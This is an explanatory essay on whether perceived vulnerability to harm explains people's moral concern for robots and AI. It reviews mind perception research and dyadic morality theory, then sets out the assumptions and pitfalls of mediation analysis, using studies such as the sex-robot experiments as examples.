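# Does perceived vulnerability to harm explain moral concern for robots and AI?

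## What it means to say that vulnerability explains moral concern

Moral concern for artificial agents is the judgment that it matters morally how people treat a robot, a chatbot or another AI system. Psychologists usually measure it by describing some mistreatment and asking how wrong it was, how much blame or punishment the culprit deserves, or what protection the agent ought to have. The answers depend on the agent as well as the act. PsyPost's *Victim characteristics sway moral views on sexual assault of sex robots* describes a study in which Anastasiia Grigoreva, Joshua Rottman and Arber Tasimi randomly assigned 790 people to read about a sex robot that had feelings, one that could plan and act, or one that was a mere mechanism. Participants then judged a sexual assault on the robot, and PsyPost reports that their judgments varied with the mental capacities described.

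A small change in a robot's description can change how much people think it feels. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, described two versions of a robot called George. Both were complex social robots that could make several thousand movements, but one could detect and show happiness, surprise and fear, while the other had no emotional abilities. In a pretest with 75 people, the emotional George averaged 3.25 on a seven-point scale of perceived capacity for feelings and emotions, and the unemotional one averaged 1.48. Ratings of the capacity to think and act did not differ significantly (4.24 and 3.90). In the experiments, half of the participants then read that a Dr. Richardson frequently stabs a scalpel into George's sensors. Richardson does the same thing to both Georges, so if people condemn him more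 for stabbing the emotional one, the description must be responsible, but that would not explain how it has this effect.

One answer is a causal chain:

description of the agent → perceived vulnerability → moral concern

Perceived vulnerability is how easily an observer thinks the agent can be harmed, whether or not it can be. Psychologists call a variable in this middle position a mediator. The hypothesis is fairly demanding because both arrows stand for causes. The description has to change the impression, and the impression has to change the judgment. If some readers of the emotional description thought George was no easier to harm than a toaster, they should condemn Richardson less than otherwise similar readers who thought George was vulnerable.

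Other explanations could account for the same ratings. A description that attributes many feelings to a robot may also make it seem more humanlike. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, a study of robots as perceived moral patients (entities that others can wrong or benefit), cites evidence that people feel more empathy for highly humanlike robots than for machine-like ones. Humanlikeness could therefore increase condemnation, while perceived vulnerability rises at the same time without contributing to it. Or people could see the robot as vulnerable because they have already condemned the act.

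The hypothesis also applies to human victims. Soter, Ramirez and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *U.S. citizens' judgments of moral transgressions against fellow citizens, refugees, and undocumented immigrants*, found that people judge it worse to harm victims whom they perceive as more vulnerable. They call perceived vulnerability a partial mechanism, alongside sympathy, so it explains only some of the effect even when the victims are human. People can also attribute feelings to a robot whose description doesn't mention them. In *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, a robot's social value raised the emotional experience that people saw in it. The researchers reasoned that such a robot should then enjoy more protection from harm.

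### Five meanings of "vulnerable"

"Vulnerability", the middle link in the chain, can refer to at least five impressions, and an artificial agent can rank high on one and low on another. The agents in this table are examples to illustrate this, not research findings.

| Meaning | What the observer judges | An agent high on it | An agent low on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical fragility | How easily it breaks | A hobby drone with thin plastic rotors | A bomb-disposal robot |
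| Capacity for pain | Whether damage would hurt it | A robot dog whose maker claims that kicks hurt it | A welding arm |
| Experience in general | Whether it has feelings of any kind | A companion chatbot that seems to enjoy company | A chess program |
| Understanding of harm | Whether it grasps that someone is mistreating it | A chatbot that can explain why a remark was an insult | A robot vacuum cleaner |
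| Lack of power or protection | Whether it can resist, leave or get help | A household robot that its owner may wipe at will | An armed military drone |

A hobby drone is fragile, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. People might scold a child for stamping on one, but they would do so for the owner's sake. A companion chatbot has no body to break, yet it may still strike its users as easy to hurt.

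Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues distinguish some kinds of vulnerability in people in *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions about who is Most Vulnerable*. Someone who bleeds when cut is vulnerable to physical harm, and someone who cries after an insult is vulnerable to emotional harm. Vulnerability is also separate from a lack of power, since some people regard police officers and corporate leaders as easy to victimize despite their position. American liberals and conservatives tend to differ on this point. An observer could likewise think that a powerful AI system is easy to wrong, or that a powerless one cannot be wronged because it feels nothing.

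Womick and colleagues also insist that an assumption of vulnerability, such as the belief that children are easy to hurt, is not itself a moral judgment. The hypothesis needs this distinction, because explaining one moral judgment by another would explain very little. However, their questions may blur it. Participants rate how vulnerable a target is to harm, mistreatment and victimization, and the last two words already suggest injustice. A participant who believes that nobody can wrong a robot may rate it low on "vulnerable to mistreatment" for that reason. The vulnerability rating would then reflect the moral judgment it is meant to explain.

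Womick and colleagues ask whether targets are *especially* vulnerable because nearly everyone agrees that people can feel pain, so ratings would otherwise cluster at the top of the scale. With robots, the risk is that ratings cluster at the bottom. The unemotional George was rated 1.48 on a scale that starts at 1, so a still more mechanical description could hardly lower the rating.

"Vulnerable" also has an everyday sense that does not belong in the chain. Womick and colleagues recall a chief executive who posted a crying selfie after laying off two employees and called it the most vulnerable thing he had done. He meant that he had exposed his feelings. A robot that admits a mistake to its human partners is vulnerable in this sense. The admission is a behavior that may change how people respond to the robot, but it need not make the robot seem any easier to harm.

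### Agency and experience

The main reason to expect vulnerability to matter comes from research on mind perception, which is how people attribute mental capacities to an entity, whether or not it has them. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports 2,399 completed online surveys about thirteen characters, including a five-month-old infant, an adult man, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked the respondent to compare all 78 possible pairs of characters on one question, such as which is more able to feel pain. Eighteen of the questions concerned mental capacities. A factor analysis, which finds ratings that rise and fall together, reduced these eighteen capacities to two dimensions.

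One dimension, experience, is the perceived capacity to feel. It covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy, and it accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings. The other, agency, is the perceived capacity to plan, decide and act. It covers self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought, and it accounted for another 8%. Pain is only one of the eleven capacities under experience. Understanding that one is being harmed would presumably draw on thought and memory, which fall under agency, so two of the five meanings of "vulnerable" may lie on different dimensions.

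*On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (Lima, Zhunis and colleagues, 2021) summarizes earlier findings that people tend to attribute moderate agency and little experience to robots. Theriault and Young (2014) contrast a robot, which people can believe has complex goals while doubting that it feels pain or fear, with a human baby, which people readily believe has sensations while recognizing how little it can plan.

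The link to morality came from six further questions in the 2007 survey. In one, respondents chose which of two characters it would be more painful for them to harm if they were forced to harm one. Their answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). In another, they chose which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death. Those answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and weakly with experience (0.22). Gray and colleagues concluded that people connect agency with responsibility, and experience with rights and privileges.

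This is only suggestive evidence for the second arrow. The correlations compare thirteen characters, and Kismet was the only artificial agent among them. The harm question measured how bad the respondent would feel, which is not quite a judgment that the act is wrong. The wish to save a character from destruction, which is arguably closer to moral concern, correlated with both dimensions. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, a study of attitudes towards robots, adds that the survey did not test whether mind perception causes the moral judgment. It also notes that the survey left unclear what "harming" something that cannot feel pain would mean.

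The two dimensions may not fit robots neatly. In *Expanding the Mind Club*, Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau argue that most research has derived them from a limited range of entities. When Wieringa and colleagues analyzed their first set of ratings of George, they found three groups of capacities, one of which was "emotion understanding and morality". They got two groups only by setting the analysis to produce two, although their second experiment reproduced the two-group division.

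### A wrong as an agent harming a patient

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) built a general theory of moral judgment on this pairing, and *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018) developed it further. According to the theory, people recognize a wrong much as they recognize a bird, by comparing it with a mental template. The template is a dyad in which an intentional agent causes damage to a vulnerable patient. Perceived harm, in this sense, combines with a norm violation and negative feeling to produce condemnation. People judge an act more harshly the more closely it matches the template. A chief executive hitting a two-year-old across the face matches it almost perfectly, while a one-year-old squashing an ant barely matches it.

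Dr. Richardson's intention and the damage done by his scalpel stay the same in every version of the scene, and only the description of George, the patient, changes. If readers think the emotional George fits the role of patient better, then under the theory the scene matches the template more closely and Richardson's act should look worse to them.

However, Schein and Gray do not consistently distinguish the five meanings of vulnerability. They describe moral patients as "vulnerable feelers" and tie patienthood to experience, but they also allow a patient to be anything people perceive as vulnerable, including the environment. The difference seldom matters for animals and children, because those that seem to feel also seem easy to hurt. It matters much more for a fragile drone, or for a chatbot that seems to have feelings but no body. A study could therefore find that "vulnerability" predicts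 condemnation without showing which impression led to the condemnation.

They also add that perceiving vulnerability is not enough for a robust moral judgment, because the observer has to care about the vulnerable mind through empathy. Their example is the psychopath, who can tell that others feel but is unmoved. Someone might similarly accept that George is easy to hurt and not care. The chain may therefore need another link between the impression of vulnerability and moral concern, or it may hold only for people already disposed to empathize with machines.

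Critics of the theory mainly question its scope. *SPSP's Volkswagen Moral Psychology*, an essay on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, asks whether a promise to reduce the multitude of moral constructs to harm is too good to be true. In moral foundations theory, the main rival account, harm is one moral concern among several, along with others such as loyalty and purity. On that view, a person could condemn the assault of a sex robot as degrading without thinking of the robot as a victim. Schein and Gray would reply that people who call such acts wrong do perceive harm in them, even when researchers have designed the case to be harmless. The claim about robots does not depend on settling this dispute, because both sides accept that perceived harm can cause moral judgment, and the chain requires only that it does so in the case of robots.

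This explanation concerns perceived vulnerability. Schein and Gray describe two turkey farmers, one who sees no harm in keeping birds in tiny cages and one who abhors it because he sees a rich mental life in them. The birds' actual capacity to suffer affects the farmers' judgments only through what each man perceives. Whether any AI system can actually be harmed is a separate question with its own literature. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, traces it back to philosophers such as Michael Scriven, who in 1960 imagined societies for the prevention of cruelty to robots, and Hilary Putnam, who wrote of the "civil rights of robots" in 1964. A participant who gives George the lowest possible rating for pain may be right, but the psychological question is how that rating affects the participant's judgment of Dr. Richardson.

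### Influence in both directions

Schein and Gray use the term "dyadic comparison" for the path from perceived harm to judgments of wrongness. Their cleanest evidence for it comes from invented verbs, which have no existing moral associations. In experiments by Hester and colleagues, participants read under time pressure that John "gished" Mary. They condemned him more when he did it intentionally than when he did it by accident, and more when Mary cried than when she laughed. Signs of suffering can thus make an act seem wrong even when the verb describing it is meaningless. But Mary is human, and the experiments varied whether she suffered, not how easily she could be hurt.

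The same theory also describes the reverse process, called dyadic completion. Once people judge an act wrong, they tend to fill in whatever part of the template is missing, often a victim. In one study by Gray, Schein and Ward, participants who read about acts such as desecrating a Bible then saw more suffering, though not more boredom, in pictures of unrelated children. Seven-year-olds who learned that an arbitrary act was "just wrong" came to associate it with harm. Robots can also fill the role of victim. People attribute more capacity for pain to a robot when they read that someone harmed it on purpose, an effect researchers call the harm-made mind.

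The social-relational view of the philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh also reverses the usual order. As Lima and colleagues describe it, a machine's moral status arises from how people relate to it, not from properties they first detect in it. This is a claim about the basis of moral status, but Lima and colleagues derived a psychological prediction from it: interacting with an AI system should change the moral standing people give it. Their experiments with AI-generated art found no significant effect of this kind. These experiments do not test dyadic completion, which makes a narrower prediction about what people see in a victim after condemning an act.

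Schein and Gray think the two paths form a loop, in which perceptions of harm and of wrongness adjust to each other more or less at once rather than in a slow series of separate steps. This is psychologically plausible, but it makes it hard to tell which came first. Participants in the George experiments read the description and the stabbing on the same page before they answered any questions. In the sex-robot study, participants also rated vulnerability and blame after reading the scenario. Someone who rates the robot as easy to hurt and the culprit as very blameworthy could have reached those answers by either path, and Schein and Gray expect the two ratings to rise together in both cases.

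## How mediation analysis works and what it assumes

Psychologists usually study this problem with mediation analysis, a statistical method that splits a description's total effect on moral concern into two parts. The indirect effect is the part estimated to operate through perceived vulnerability, and the direct effect is the rest. Researchers calculate the indirect effect by multiplying coefficients from two regressions. The second regression, which relates perceived vulnerability to moral concern, compares readers who found the robot vulnerable with readers who didn't, but those impressions weren't randomly assigned.

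### The two regressions

Suppose that half of the participants read about the unemotional George (X = 0) and half about the emotional one (X = 1). All of them rate how easy George is to hurt (M, the mediator) and how wrong it was to stab him (Y). A researcher then fits two equations:

M = i + aX

Y = j + c′X + bM

The constants i and j set the baseline, and each equation has an error term for differences between individual readers. The coefficient a is how much the emotional description changes the average vulnerability rating. The coefficient b is the difference in wrongness that goes with one extra point of vulnerability among people who read the same description. The coefficient c′ is the difference in wrongness between the two groups at the same vulnerability rating.

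Putting the first equation into the second gives Y = (j + bi) + (c′ + ab)X, so the total effect c is:

c = c′ + ab

If the emotional description raises perceived vulnerability by 1.5 points, and each point is associated with 0.4 points more condemnation, the indirect effect ab is 0.6. If readers of the emotional description condemn Dr. Richardson 1.0 point more overall, the remaining 0.4 is the direct effect.

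Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010) point out in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* that ab always equals c − c′ when a researcher fits linear equations by least squares. This identity follows from algebra rather than psychology, so it holds for any three columns of numbers, even when M has no influence on Y.

Imai and colleagues therefore define the indirect effect without mentioning regression. Take one reader and keep the description she reads fixed. Now change only her impression of George's vulnerability, from the one the unemotional description would have given her to the one the emotional description would have given her. The indirect effect is the resulting change in her condemnation:

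Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0))

Here t is the description she reads, and M(1) and M(0) are the two impressions. Nobody can observe both terms for the same reader. A woman who reads about the unemotional George can report how wrong the stabbing seems given the impression she formed, but not how wrong it would seem if the same words had left her with the impression she would have formed of the emotional George. Researchers have to estimate the missing answer from other readers, and the method works only if those readers are comparable to her.

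Using the product ab as the indirect effect also assumes that the relations are linear and that a one-point increase in perceived vulnerability has the same effect on the outcome for both Georges. If the effect is stronger for the emotional George, each description has its own indirect effect, and the researcher has to add an interaction term for X and M.

### "Full" mediation, "partial" mediation and suppression

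The classic procedure dates from a 1986 article by Reuben Baron and David Kenny. *Traditional Approach*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, describes its three regressions: Y on X, M on X, and Y on both X and M. Originally, the first had to show a significant total effect, because otherwise there seemed to be nothing to mediate. If a and b were also significant, mediation counted as "partial" when the direct effect was smaller than the total effect but still significant, and "full" when the direct effect was no longer significant.

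These steps test a and b separately, but not their product, ab. During the 2000s researchers increasingly turned to bootstrapping, which *Mediation analysis revisited* describes as more powerful at identifying mediators in simulations. The product of two estimates usually has a lopsided sampling distribution, so a symmetric interval around the estimate fits it badly. Bootstrapping instead builds the interval by resampling the data. From a sample of 200 participants, a computer draws 200 at random with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates a, b and ab. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the products form the interval. If zero lies outside it, the researcher reports a significant indirect effect.

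Kristopher Preacher and Andrew Hayes helped popularize the bootstrap with a 2004 article, and in 2008 they covered models with several mediators at once. Hayes then wrote PROCESS, an add-on for common statistics packages that runs the regressions and the bootstrap from ready-made templates. Even so, Meule (2019) complains in *Contemporary Understanding of Mediation Testing* that outdated ideas about mediation testing are still very common among researchers.

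The bootstrap accounts only for sampling error. If b is too high because sympathetic readers give high ratings to everything, it will also be too high in nearly all of the 10,000 resamples.

Researchers stopped requiring a significant total effect partly because of suppression, in which the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and partly or wholly cancel. For example, a more humanlike description might make a robot seem easier to hurt, which raises condemnation by 0.6, but also better able to defend itself, which lowers condemnation by 0.6. The total effect would be zero even though both influences are real. Imai and colleagues consider such cases important in evaluating social programs, because a program with no overall benefit may have a useful component that something else offsets.

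But suppression can also be an artifact. Since c′ equals c minus ab, an inflated b lowers c′. Suppose a description raises condemnation by 0.5 and perceived vulnerability plays no part in that effect. If a hidden common cause produces a spurious indirect effect of 0.8, the regression will show a direct effect of −0.3, and a researcher may try to explain a negative effect that doesn't exist.

### Harm between disgust and immorality

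Schein, Ritter and Gray (2016), in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, used the method in a way typical of moral psychology. They asked why people condemn acts that disgust them, even acts that psychologists have classed as harmless. On one account, disgust leads directly to condemnation, and people cite harm afterwards to rationalize it. Dyadic morality instead predicts that people condemn disgusting acts to the extent that the acts seem harmful, so perceived harm should mediate the link between disgust and condemnation.

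In the first study, 169 American adults answered questions about how easily they feel disgust, how dangerous they think the world is, and what they think of same-sex marriage. The total effect of disgust sensitivity on condemnation of same-sex marriage was 0.32. Disgust-prone people saw more danger (a = 0.43), and people who saw more danger condemned same-sex marriage more (b = 0.54). The indirect effect, tested with 10,000 bootstrap samples, was 0.23, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.38. The remaining direct effect of 0.09 was not significant, so Schein and colleagues concluded that perceived harm "fully mediated" the link.

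That conclusion is a strong one to draw from a scale with no item about whether same-sex marriage harms anyone. Its items covered such things as whether chaos and anarchy could soon erupt. Schein and colleagues controlled for age and political orientation, but many other factors, including a religious upbringing, could lead a person both to expect anarchy and to disapprove of same-sex marriage.

The second study measured perceived harm more directly. Each of 145 people read one of ten statements about religion, such as "God does not exist", and rated their disgust and how harmful and immoral the statement was. The total effect of disgust on immorality ratings was 0.72, of which 0.52 ran through perceived harm. The remaining 0.19 was not significant, so this was again "full" mediation. In an exploratory analysis, Schein and colleagues replaced harm with anger. The indirect effect through anger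 was 0.45, the direct effect was only marginally significant (p = .07), and they reported that anger also "fully mediated" the link.

The two indirect effects add up to 0.97, which is more than the total effect they are supposed to divide. This can happen because angry readers also tend to see harm, and a model with a single mediator attributes to it any effect it shares with the omitted one. "Full" mediation therefore doesn't show that a mediator is the only route, or even a real one. Fiedler and Harris (2018), in *Unwarranted inferences from statistical mediation tests*, analyzed articles published in 2015 and criticized researchers for treating one significant test as proof of the true mediator without testing alternatives. Schein and colleagues did test an alternative mediator, and it also passed the test.

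Suppression occurred in their third study, in which another 169 people rated 24 acts, ranging from finding a hair in one's food to stealing from a neighbor. The total effect of disgust on immorality was 0.37, with indirect effects of 0.48 through harm and 0.13 through weirdness, and a direct effect of −0.24. At equal levels of harm and weirdness, the more disgusting acts seemed less immoral. Schein and colleagues suggest that this is because the list included plainly immoral acts, such as stealing from a neighbor, which is very wrong but not disgusting. When they removed those acts, the direct effect changed from negative to slightly positive (0.05).

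Schein and colleagues concede that mediation analysis isn't strict causal evidence. But they argue that there is no causation without correlation, so disgust can't directly cause condemnation if the two are no longer associated once the model includes harm. This inference can fail because two real influences can cancel each other out, which is called suppression. Stronger evidence comes from the separate experiments they cite, which manipulated harm. In one, participants condemned acts more after reading that the acts had caused others to suffer.

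### What random assignment leaves open

Schein and colleagues measured disgust in all three studies and did not randomly assign it, so even path a could reflect some other difference between disgust-prone people and everyone else. Experiments with robots can avoid this problem. If a coin toss decides who reads about the emotional George, the two groups of readers are alike on average before they start, so any systematic difference in their vulnerability ratings or their condemnation must come from the description. Random assignment therefore lets researchers estimate both a and c as causal effects.

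Random assignment doesn't identify b. The sex-robot study, for example, randomly assigned the robot's mental capacities, but not how vulnerable people thought the robot was. To estimate b, a researcher compares people who read the same description but formed different impressions of the robot's vulnerability, and these people are likely to differ in other ways. Someone who is tender-hearted towards machines in general may rate George as easy to hurt and also condemn Richardson harshly. Her tenderness is a confounder, an unmeasured common cause of both ratings. If enough readers are like her, the estimate of b will be positive even if perceived vulnerability has no influence on moral judgment.

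Imai and colleagues call the assumption that rules this out sequential ignorability. Its first part concerns X, and assigning X by coin toss satisfies it. The second part is that the mediator is as good as random among people with the same description and the same measured background. Researchers can make this more plausible by measuring traits such as empathy and attitudes towards robots before anyone reads the description, and adjusting for them. They can never verify it, because there may always be a common cause they didn't measure.

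An error in b also biases c′, even though X was randomized. Two readers might both rate George's vulnerability at 4 on a seven-point scale. One read about the emotional George, for whom a 4 is ordinary. The other read about the unemotional George, whom most people rate near the bottom, so this reader is probably unusually sympathetic to machines. Because the regression compares people with equal vulnerability ratings, it matches ordinary readers in one group with unusually sympathetic readers in the other, which undoes the balance that random assignment created.

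Condemnation could also come first and raise perceived vulnerability, as in dyadic completion, and this would also make path b positive. Asking about vulnerability first doesn't rule this out, because a participant can condemn the stabbing while still reading about it. In the same-sex marriage study, Schein and colleagues varied whether the harm questions came before or after the moral ones, and the order didn't affect the results. This makes it less likely that one set of questions influenced answers to the other, but it doesn't show whether participants perceived harm before they made a moral judgment.

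A third problem arises when the two measures overlap in meaning. In the study of religious statements, participants rated how threatening, dangerous and harmful the statement was on the harm scale, and how morally wrong, blameworthy and immoral it was on the moral scale. The two scales correlated at 0.77. A devout participant who simply disliked "God does not exist" could express that dislike on all six items. Questions about whether a robot is vulnerable to mistreatment and whether someone mistreated it could overlap in the same way.

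### One attitude behind two ratings

An invented example shows how far these problems can go. Suppose each reader has a single attitude L towards George, a general sense of being on his side. The emotional description raises it by one point, and people also vary for reasons of their own:

L = X + u, where u has a variance of 1

Both ratings simply express this attitude, each with its own random noise of variance 0.5:

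M = L + noise

Y = L + noise

Perceived vulnerability has no effect on condemnation here. If an experimenter could raise M by itself, Y wouldn't move.

The regressions still produce a substantial indirect effect. The description raises both ratings by one point, so a = 1 and c = 1. Among readers of the same description, M has a variance of 1.5 (1 from the attitude and 0.5 from noise), and its covariance with Y is 1 because they share only the attitude. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives b = 1/1.5 = 0.67. The indirect effect is therefore 0.67 and the direct effect is 0.33. Because M and Y are built in the same way, swapping them gives the same numbers, so the researcher could equally conclude that condemnation mediates the effect of the description on perceived vulnerability.

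Whether the mediation looks "full" or "partial" depends on how many people took part. The table shows what a researcher would typically see with two groups of equal size.

| Participants | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Standard error of direct effect | 95% interval for direct effect | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.33 | about 0.20 | −0.05 to 0.72 | "Full" mediation |
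| 400 | 0.67 | 0.33 | about 0.10 | 0.14 to 0.53 | "Partial" mediation |

Because estimates vary from sample to sample, the direct effect would be nonsignificant in about six in ten studies of 100 people and significant in about nine in ten studies of 400, even though the readers' psychology is the same in both. The smaller study would still usually find a significant indirect effect, since the interval for that effect runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.0.

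The direct effect of 0.33 comes from measurement error in M rather than a second psychological route. Because M is a noisy measure of the attitude, adjusting for it removes only two-thirds of the attitude's influence on Y, and the rest appears in the coefficient for X. If the researcher improved the vulnerability scale until it captured the attitude perfectly, b would rise to 1 and the direct effect would fall to zero, so the false mediation would look complete.

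### Reversing the arrow

The size or significance of the indirect effect can't settle the direction of path b, though researchers sometimes run the model both ways and keep the version with the larger or more significant effect. *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class* (Cintron and Thoemmes, 2026) gives a counterexample. In its true model, X affects M slightly (0.10), M affects Y moderately (0.40), and X affects Y directly and strongly (0.70), so the indirect effect is only 0.04. Reversing the arrow between M and Y and fitting this wrong model to the same correlations raises the indirect effect to 0.65, with a direct effect of −0.55. Choosing the model with the larger indirect effect would therefore select the wrong one, and measures of fit wouldn't help because both models fit the data identically.

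With three measured variables and no assumptions about their order, Cintron and Thoemmes count 25 models that can be estimated and fit equally well. Randomizing X leaves three: M causes Y, Y causes M, or a hidden common cause produces both. George faces the same three possibilities after random assignment, and he can't tell which is correct from any calculation on the three columns of ratings. Cintron and Thoemmes also repeat an older observation, citing Fiedler and colleagues (2011) among others, that a mediator is statistically indistinguishable from a confounder. MacKinnon, Fairchild and Fritz (2007), in *Mediation Analysis*, define a mediating variable as one that transmits an effect, which is a causal claim, and the correlations can't show whether it is true of M.

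Knowing how a study was run can still rule out some models. Cintron and Thoemmes discuss an experiment in which participants read about different types of protest, rated how constructively disruptive the protest was, and said whether they supported concessions to the protesters. They find it plausible that perceived disruption came before support for concessions, since the articles described the disruption. But they think it implausible that the two had no common causes, because nobody had randomized either one. For robots, even the argument about order is weaker because of the harm-made mind, the effect in which seeing an entity harmed leads people to attribute more mind to it.

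*Response to Thoemmes and Lemmer (2019) regarding mediation analysis* argues that when researchers measure the mediator after the outcome, as they often do, running the model with the arrows reversed is a check for artificial mediation. The concern is reasonable, because someone who has just called Richardson's act terrible may rate George as vulnerable to be consistent. But comparing the sizes of the two indirect effects is a poor check. In the invented example, raising the noise in M to 1.0 and lowering the noise in Y to 0.25 gives an indirect effect of 0.50 with M as the mediator and 0.80 with Y as the mediator. The effect is larger when the mediator is the rating that measures the attitude more precisely, even though neither rating causes the other.

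Schein and colleagues also report reverse models, which mostly yielded nonsignificant indirect effects. In the third study, the reverse model placed disgust between harm and moral condemnation. This swapped the predictor and the mediator but kept condemnation as the outcome. Testing dyadic completion would have required swapping harm and condemnation, and even then the sizes of the coefficients couldn't have settled the question.

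### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Although researchers can't rule out a common cause, they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain away their result. Imai and colleagues do this with a number called ρ (rho), the correlation between the error terms of the two regressions. If no hidden variable influences both M and Y, ρ is zero. If tender-hearted readers give higher ratings on both, ρ is positive. For any assumed value of ρ, the corrected indirect effect is:

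a × (s_Y / s_M) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))]

Here r is the correlation between M and Y among people in the same condition, and s_Y and s_M are the standard deviations of Y and M within a condition. The formula reduces to the ordinary ab when ρ = 0. The indirect effect is zero when ρ = r, because the expression in brackets is then zero.

Imai and colleagues applied this to a field experiment with 1,801 unemployed workers, some of whom attended job-search workshops. The workshops seemed to reduce depression slightly by raising workers' confidence in their search, with an indirect effect of −0.016 on a five-point scale. The effect would fall to zero at a ρ of about −0.17 or −0.25, depending on the condition, so a fairly weak common cause could account for it. A finding from another study was considerably more robust, with a threshold of 0.48. Imai and colleagues stress that there is no absolute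 cutoff, and regard a mediation analysis without a sensitivity analysis as incomplete.

An indirect effect can be spurious even if only a high ρ would eliminate it. In the invented example, the ratings correlate at 0.67 within each condition, so the indirect effect vanishes only at ρ = 0.67. At ρ = 0.5, it is still 0.24. The result looks more robust than either finding that Imai and colleagues discuss, but it is spurious because the true ρ is 0.67. Such a strong hidden cause is much more plausible when the same person makes both ratings of the same robot a minute apart than when the mediator is a blood test and the outcome is a hospital admission.

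### Manipulating the mediator

The obvious remedy is to randomize perceived vulnerability as well. Steven Spencer, Mark Zanna and Geoffrey Fong argued in 2005 that psychologists should often establish a causal chain through a series of experiments. One experiment varies the description and measures perceived vulnerability, which gives path a. Another varies perceived vulnerability and measures condemnation, which gives the second link. There, everyone might read about the emotional George, but half would learn that his pain signals persist for days after an injury, and the other half that they shut off at once. If the first group condemns Richardson more, the difference can't come from tender-hearted readers, because random assignment has spread them evenly across both groups. It also can't come from condemnation that preceded the manipulation.

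The weakness of this design is that experimenters can change a reader's impression only by changing the text, which may alter other things too. Persistent pain may make George seem more humanlike, or Richardson more cruel, since he goes on stabbing a robot whose pain lasts for days. It also changes how much harm the scalpel does in the story, while perceived vulnerability is supposed to be how *easily* George can be harmed. Any of these changes could increase condemnation.

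Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring likely side effects, such as humanlikeness and the culprit's perceived cruelty, and by using several manipulations with different side effects. One version might vary George's pain signals, another whether he can call for help, and a third whether he understands what is happening to him. If condemnation follows perceived vulnerability in all three, an explanation that fits only one version becomes less likely. If the results differ, they could help show which meaning of "vulnerable" matters, since each version corresponds to a different one.

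Bullock, Green and Ha, in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), welcome the move towards experiments on mediators but warn that even experiments can't overcome some threats to inference. *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search* concludes that identifying a causal mechanism requires strong assumptions that researchers can't test.

One such threat is that people may respond differently from one another. Suppose the emotional description raises perceived vulnerability by two points in half of readers, but their condemnation doesn't depend on vulnerability. The other half ignore the description, but they condemn the culprit one point more for each point an experimenter adds to perceived vulnerability. The first experiment will give an average a of 1 and the second an average b of 0.5, which multiply to an indirect effect of 0.5. But the description doesn't increase any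 reader's condemnation by making George seem vulnerable. A researcher could look for this problem by measuring attitudes towards machines beforehand and checking whether the kinds of people whose impressions respond to the description are also the kinds whose condemnation responds to vulnerability.

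## Experiments that measured vulnerability as a mediator

*When does "no" mean no? Insights from sex robots* (Grigoreva, Rottman and Tasimi, *Cognition*, 2024) tests the causal chain fairly directly, because the same participants read a description, rated the robot's vulnerability and judged the culprit. The paper reports four experiments with a total of 2,104 American adults, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to complete studies. The researchers preregistered every experiment, recording their plans before they collected data. They mainly wanted to know how a victim's characteristics affect judgments of sexual assault. Using a robot as the victim let them add or remove a mental capacity by changing the text, which would be hard to do credibly with a human.

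### Sex robots with different minds

In the first experiment, 790 people each read about a sex robot that could plan, could feel, or was merely mechanical. According to PsyPost, they then rated how much blame and punishment the culprit deserved, how vulnerable the robot was to harm, and how capable it was of sexual consent. They blamed the culprit more and wanted more punishment when the robot could plan or feel. The robot's perceived vulnerability and capacity to consent both mediated this difference.

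In the second experiment, 389 people read a news article about a man and his sex robot. The researchers had rewritten the material to make the three robots more distinct. Participants again showed more moral concern for the planning robot and the feeling robot than for the mechanical one, and this time perceived vulnerability "fully mediated" the effect.

The planning robot's result is hard to explain with a simple version of dyadic morality, under which a robot that plans but doesn't feel should gain little protection. Readers may have attributed feelings to it anyway. A robot that makes plans seems to want things, and someone could frustrate those wants. Ladak, Harris and Anthis note in *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities* that studies have linked a range of features to the moral consideration of AI, and a description of one feature may suggest others. Ratings of how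 much the planning robot could feel would help test this, but PsyPost doesn't report any.

Participants may instead have understood "vulnerable" as being able to grasp that someone is mistreating you. A robot that can plan and decide would rank high on this even if it felt no pain. Vulnerability in this sense would still explain the judgments, but it would depend on agency and have little to do with pain.

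Consent provides a third explanation. A robot that can make decisions can refuse, and an assault overrides its refusal, whereas using a toaster requires no consent. However, greater capacity to consent doesn't always make an assault seem worse. Children can't give sexual consent, and people condemn assaults on them especially harshly. The relation could therefore be curved, with condemnation lowest for an object that needs no consent, highest for a childlike mind that can't give it, and in between for an adult mind that can give or refuse it. A regression that fits a straight line would miss this curve. The line could slope upwards if participants compared a machine with something like an adult, even though it would slope downwards from a child to an adult.

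The experiment also had no neutral robot for comparison. The planning robot gained protection only relative to a robot described as a mechanism, and that description may have lowered moral concern by reminding readers that the robot was a machine. If so, the planning robot may have received about as much concern as a robot with no description would have. A fourth group, told only that the victim was a sex robot, could have shown whether the other descriptions raised concern or the mechanical one lowered it.

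### Reading "fully mediated"

The "full" mediation in the second experiment may partly reflect its smaller sample, which had about 130 people per condition compared with about 263 in the first. If the ratings varied equally in both experiments, the standard errors would be about 1.4 times as large in the second, making a remaining direct effect easier to miss. But the direct effect may have actually shrunk if the news article removed other differences between the robots.

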